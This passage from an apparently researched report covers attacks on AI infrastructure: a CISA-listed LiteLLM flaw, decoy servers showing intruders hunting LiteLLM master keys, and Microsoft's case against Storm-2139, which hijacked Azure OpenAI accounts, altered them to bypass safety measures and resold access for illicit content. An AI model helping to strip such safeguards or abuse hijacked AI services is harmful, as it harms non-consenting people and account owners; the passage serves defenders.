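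The listing reached people who may never have read a security company's blog. CISA told civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw by 22 June. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* passed the warning on in Thailand. In Taiwan, a university forwarded an alert from the national response team, TWCERT/CC's *CISA Adds 7 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to KEV Catalog* (2026). Makers of other products also used the CVE number to refer to the same problem. Red Hat, for instance, cited it when announcing fixes for three versions of OpenShift AI.

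Two days after the listing, CISA (2026) issued a directive that changed how agencies decide what to fix first. Besides the catalogue, agencies now consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. CISA rates the LiteLLM flaw as giving total control but not as automatable.

In some cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the update. Decoy traces can be especially useful for this check. An administrator who knows that intruders on Wiz's decoys installed mining software and looked for LiteLLM's master key has a better idea of what to search for.

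### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to hijacked AI accounts. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, its members used customer credentials found in public sources. They altered the AI services to bypass safety measures, then resold access with instructions for making illicit content, including sexual images of people who had not consented.

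Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Continues Crackdown On Global GenAI Cybercrime Network* reports that the company asked a Virginia court for control of the network's infrastructure and later exposed six developers, two of them in the United States. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced that an amended complaint would name the main developers of the tools.

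The accounts of the case do not credit decoys. Microsoft was in a much stronger position than a decoy operator because the network had used stolen credentials to misuse Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The company could therefore point to real victims and examine its own records. An attacker who uses a decoy server causes little direct loss, and the server's operator normally cannot see the attacker's payment or account records without a court order.

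The case also casts doubt on Pillar's claim to have found the first LLMjacking marketplace with an identified operator, because Microsoft had taken action against named members of a resale network 11 months earlier. The operation Pillar described may still be the first documented one built around exposed servers instead of stolen customer credentials.

### Publication and its effects

Publishing a trace helps defenders who have no decoy of their own. Pillar's advice to put passwords on AI servers is useful even if Pillar has named the wrong person. But attackers can read the same report, rent new addresses and change their tools. ChannelE2E reports that Microsoft's first complaint caused a stir within Storm-2139, so its members were evidently following Microsoft's actions.

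An operator can reduce this problem by sending addresses and keys privately to the companies that can act on them, and publishing a description of the attack later. The description can leave out anything that identifies the decoy. Waiting leaves other defenders without the information for a time, so a serious flaw under active attack may justify publishing sooner.

Mistakes are harder to contain. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) describes a dispute over a report that did not involve a honeypot. In December 2025, Koi Security linked websites of MeetingTV, a videoconferencing company, to a Chinese hacking operation. Six weeks later, Koi removed one of MeetingTV's domains from the report and said it had no evidence of a connection. MeetingTV still sued, and its chief executive says that security products continued to block the company. He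 says most of the vendors he contacted either did not reply or said their customers would expect the block to stay.

By early June 2026, some vendors had lowered their rating of the domain from malicious to medium risk. Koi argues that its report was protected speech, that it never called MeetingTV the attacker, and that vendors may have blocked the sites for other reasons. MeetingTV blames an AI error, but Axios found no direct evidence of one in the court filings. Whoever is right, a correction to the original report did not undo all the blocks. An operator who publishes an address should therefore keep a list of everyone who received it and send them any correction directly.

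None of the accounts of Bizarre Bazaar measures whether publication reduced abuse. Other addresses in the range that Pillar told defenders to block remained active. ReportedIP, a website with machine-written assessments, lists 686 honeypot reports about one of them between August 2025 and May 2026, a period that spans Pillar's publication. For another, CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, lists about 2,100 reports of unwanted traffic on 2 October 2026 alone. Unwanted traffic from the range therefore continued after publication, but these addresses may belong to other customers of the host, so the reports do not show that Hecker's operation continued.

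Legal action may not have a lasting effect either. Microsoft describes disrupting cybercrime as "often continuous, not one-and-done", because criminals adapt and rebuild.

An operator could measure the effect of abuse reports by choosing 200 active addresses and reporting a random half immediately and the rest a month later. Suppose that after two weeks, 70 of the 100 reported addresses had gone quiet, compared with 50 of the 100 unreported ones. The reports would account for about 20 of the 70, whereas all 70 would be attributed to them in a before-and-after count. The delay would leave some victims exposed for longer, so the operator should exclude addresses involved in serious attacks from the experiment. The operator would also need data from other people's sensors and a way to recognise the same behaviour at new addresses, since an attacker who disappears from one decoy may have moved.
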